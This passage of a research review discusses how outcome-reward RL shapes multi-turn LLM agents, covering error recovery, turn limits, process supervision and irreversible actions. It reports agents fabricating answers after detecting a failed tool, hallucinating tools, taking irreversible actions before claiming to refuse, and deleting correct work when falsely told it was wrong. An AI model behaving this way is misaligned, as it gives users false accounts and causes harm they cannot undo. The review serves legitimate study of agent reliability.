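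Still, the decline appeared during training as well as in the final model. On the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single actions, measured on a fixed set of states, fell by 0.097. The pattern depends on the algorithm. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, also improved ordinary actions in FrozenLake, where states repeat, but not in coding.

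*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with a different measure. After training with only outcome rewards, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multi-turn tool use rose from 45.5% to 53.0%, but when given a request and no tools, it hallucinated a tool 62.2% of the time, up from 59.8%. Both measures also rose for the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models. Hallucination increased even though the training data included requests that the available tools couldn't fulfil.

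#### Why recovery might improve

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total over 100 turns and planted wrong answers in the history to test whether the models would continue a pattern of mistakes. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made, even though each new step was scored separately from the earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem.

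RL-trained Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode were unaffected even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may shift a model from continuing its context towards succeeding at the task. But the thinking models also could not see their earlier reasoning, which could explain the result too.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, compared RL and SFT more directly by training copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on simple tool-use tasks with similar amounts of compute. When a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete and named a replacement, the RL model switched to the replacement, but the SFT model often continued as if the call had worked. The SFT demonstrations contained only successful calls, so training had never required the model to check the tool's output for errors.

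That is a problem with the demonstrations more than with supervised training. After Lv and colleagues added failures and corrected continuations to the demonstrations, the SFT model lost 5.3 points of accuracy when tools redirected it, instead of 45.3. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained a computer-use model on 8,577 demonstrations of recovery. This helped much more than training on the same amount of text from successful attempts at the same tasks, though the model still struggled to repair everything when it took over late.

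RL can also train recovery more directly. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) turns each failed tool call into a new starting point, adds an explanation of the error, and has the model try several ways to continue. On BFCL v4, this raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points. Multi-turn RL is one way to teach recovery, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether single-turn RL or demonstrations of recovery would have worked as well on their tasks.

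### Plausible actions, improbable attempts

If the RL model's individual actions are unremarkable, the original model should assign them reasonably high probability. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench by computing each action's probability under the original model. The average negative log-probability was 12.20 for the RL model's actions and 10.25 for the original model's own, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

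Small differences multiply over a whole attempt, however. Suppose a successful attempt takes 20 actions. If the original model gives each one a probability of 0.7, it produces the whole sequence with probability

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008,

or about once in 1,250 attempts. If RL raises each probability to 0.9, the figure is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about once in eight. Every action was already the original model's most likely choice, yet with 128 attempts it would have only about a 10% chance of producing this sequence. That would explain how RL can add successes that repeated sampling from the original model rarely finds.

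The measured gap of 1.95 corresponds to a factor of about seven per action, or nearly 10¹⁷ over 20 actions. This factor is for one exact sequence. The original model could complete the same task with different words or commands, so it wasn't necessarily 10¹⁷ times less likely to succeed.

For complete attempts, the researchers added up log π\_RL − log π\_original over every turn, this time including the model's reasoning. The total averaged about 228 for the RL model's successful attempts and 26 for the original model's. A large gap remained when they compared attempts of similar length.

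The 26 is more informative than the 228. Averaged over everything a model writes, its own log-probability is always at least as high as another model's, so training that changed only the wording would also produce a positive number. The average difference over all the original model's attempts has to be zero or negative, but over its successes it was positive. RL apparently made the model more likely to do things that already worked.

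The five questions that only the GRPO model solved in the study by Zhai and colleagues fit this explanation. On each one, the original model found the right first paragraph but did not use it to make the right second search. The GRPO model began with nearly the same search and then made the right second search.

### When turns run short

Recovering from an error uses extra turns. If the invented 20-turn task allows exactly 20 turns, the model cannot repair any errors, and its success rate falls from 0.90²⁰ ≈ 12% before training to 0.88²⁰ ≈ 8% after it. The same training more than doubled the success rate when the model had turns to spare.

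Zhu and colleagues observed this kind of reversal. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit. The prompt always included the limit and the number of turns left.

| Task and full limit | Original, 25% | GRPO, 25% | BudgetMix, 25% | Original, 100% | GRPO, 100% | BudgetMix, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
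| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Coding, 10 turns | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL, 24 turns | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 turns | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

The model trained with GRPO scored higher than the original model on every task when both had all their turns. With a quarter of the turns, it scored lower on three tasks and tied on the fourth. At 8 billion parameters, the GRPO model scored lower on all four under the short limit, and the gap was largest on coding, where it scored 31.5% and the original model 42.8%. Coding and database tasks were still possible under that limit, because the model submits a complete program or query on every turn and could succeed on the first.

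Besides dependence on repairs, another possible cause is the unfamiliar prompt. Ordinary GRPO had always trained with the full turn limit, so its training included no prompts announcing two or three turns.

RL may also teach a model to do less in each turn. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday requests by writing code that calls apps. With a 15-turn limit, the original 9-billion-parameter model made 1.45 calls per turn in the attempts it finished in time. After RL that rewarded only task success, it made 1.03. Making fewer calls per turn does no harm when turns are unlimited, but it wastes turns when they are scarce. The RL model still generally succeeded within the limit more often than the original, so RL doesn't inevitably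 make a model worse under a turn limit.

#### Scoring each action

Process supervision, which rewards individual actions, could make a model rely less on later repairs. Zhu and colleagues first tested this by rewarding every FrozenLake move according to its exact score, Q\*, which largely removed the weakness at short turn limits. Methods that infer credit from outcomes also helped. With a quarter of the turns, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% with GiGPO and 38.5% with PPO, about 10 points above GRPO.

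The benefit mostly disappeared on tasks without exact scores. On coding at the short limit, GiGPO and PPO scored 28.8% and 29.5%, no better than GRPO and below the original model. On BFCL they gained at most 1.7 points over GRPO. GPT-5.6-Sol also rated each action from 0 to 10, but its ratings weren't consistently useful as supervision, especially on BFCL.

Lu and colleagues had more success with a narrower signal, which compares how well the same text fits two versions of a situation, such as one where the user has given a phone number and one where the number is missing. Adding this signal to the outcome reward lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of hallucinated tools from 62.2% to 56.1% and raised its multi-turn accuracy by another 2.2 points. The method needs more preparation than an outcome reward because someone has to construct the paired situations.

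#### Training with varied limits

BudgetMix changes only the turn limit. For each task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the usual number of turns, states it in the prompt, and gives no reward to an attempt that runs out of turns. All attempts compared by GRPO share the same limit. Short limits reward the model for getting early turns right, and it still practises recovering from mistakes when the limit is long. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) had already varied the length of attempts during RL, but it followed a curriculum instead of choosing lengths at random.

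BudgetMix beat training at the full limit by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and by 1.3 points with all of them, across GRPO, GiGPO and PPO, both model sizes and all four tasks. It also prevented the decline in single-action scores. These figures measure success in at least one of eight attempts, so they don't show how much a user who runs the agent once would gain.

Results from Lamb and colleagues suggest a possible improvement. One of their methods stops each attempt at its limit, much like BudgetMix. Another also gives zero reward for exceeding the limit, but lets the attempt continue, so training can also discourage actions taken past the limit. Averaged over eight experiments, the second method came within 3.3 points of the best result at each limit, while the first came within 7.6. The second method takes more computation because the model must generate the extra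 turns.

### When mistakes can't be undone

An agent that relies on repairs is a worse choice where mistakes can't be repaired. In the invented example, the figures are then the same 12% and 8% as with no spare turns, because such a mistake ends the attempt even if turns remain. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later.

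Zhu and colleagues warn about financial and database operations for this reason, but their experiments don't test such operations. In the coding task, an agent can replace a bad program. The researchers measured the quality of single actions on only two tasks, and could calculate it exactly only in FrozenLake. They confirmed the dependence on turn limits with two other 8-billion-parameter models and on Terminal-Bench, but not the result about ordinary actions. Much larger models might make so few ordinary mistakes that the trade-off hardly matters.

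The training environment probably matters as much as the algorithm. An outcome reward gives a model little reason to avoid mistakes it can fix in time. If a wrong transfer ended the attempt with no reward, the same algorithm would favour checking first. BudgetMix gives the model more reason to avoid mistakes by removing the time to fix them, but a model trained this way could also learn to hurry, which is the wrong behaviour when a payment is irreversible.

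Training also has to reward the model for stopping when it should. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, a tool needed for the task sometimes failed and had no alternative. The RL model usually detected the failure but made up an answer anyway, since its training had rewarded answers but never refusals. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and only then claim to refuse.

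A model's readiness to fix errors can also cause harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that had done a task correctly and were then falsely told they had done it wrong. Some deleted or reversed their work. A gate outside the model held back these actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed again, which cut the rate of harmful corrections from 41.9% to 11.9%.

Such a gate doesn't depend on how the model was trained. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has taken an action with no exact undo, no improvement to the model can remove the resulting harm. Developers can reduce that harm by changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel a payment, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.
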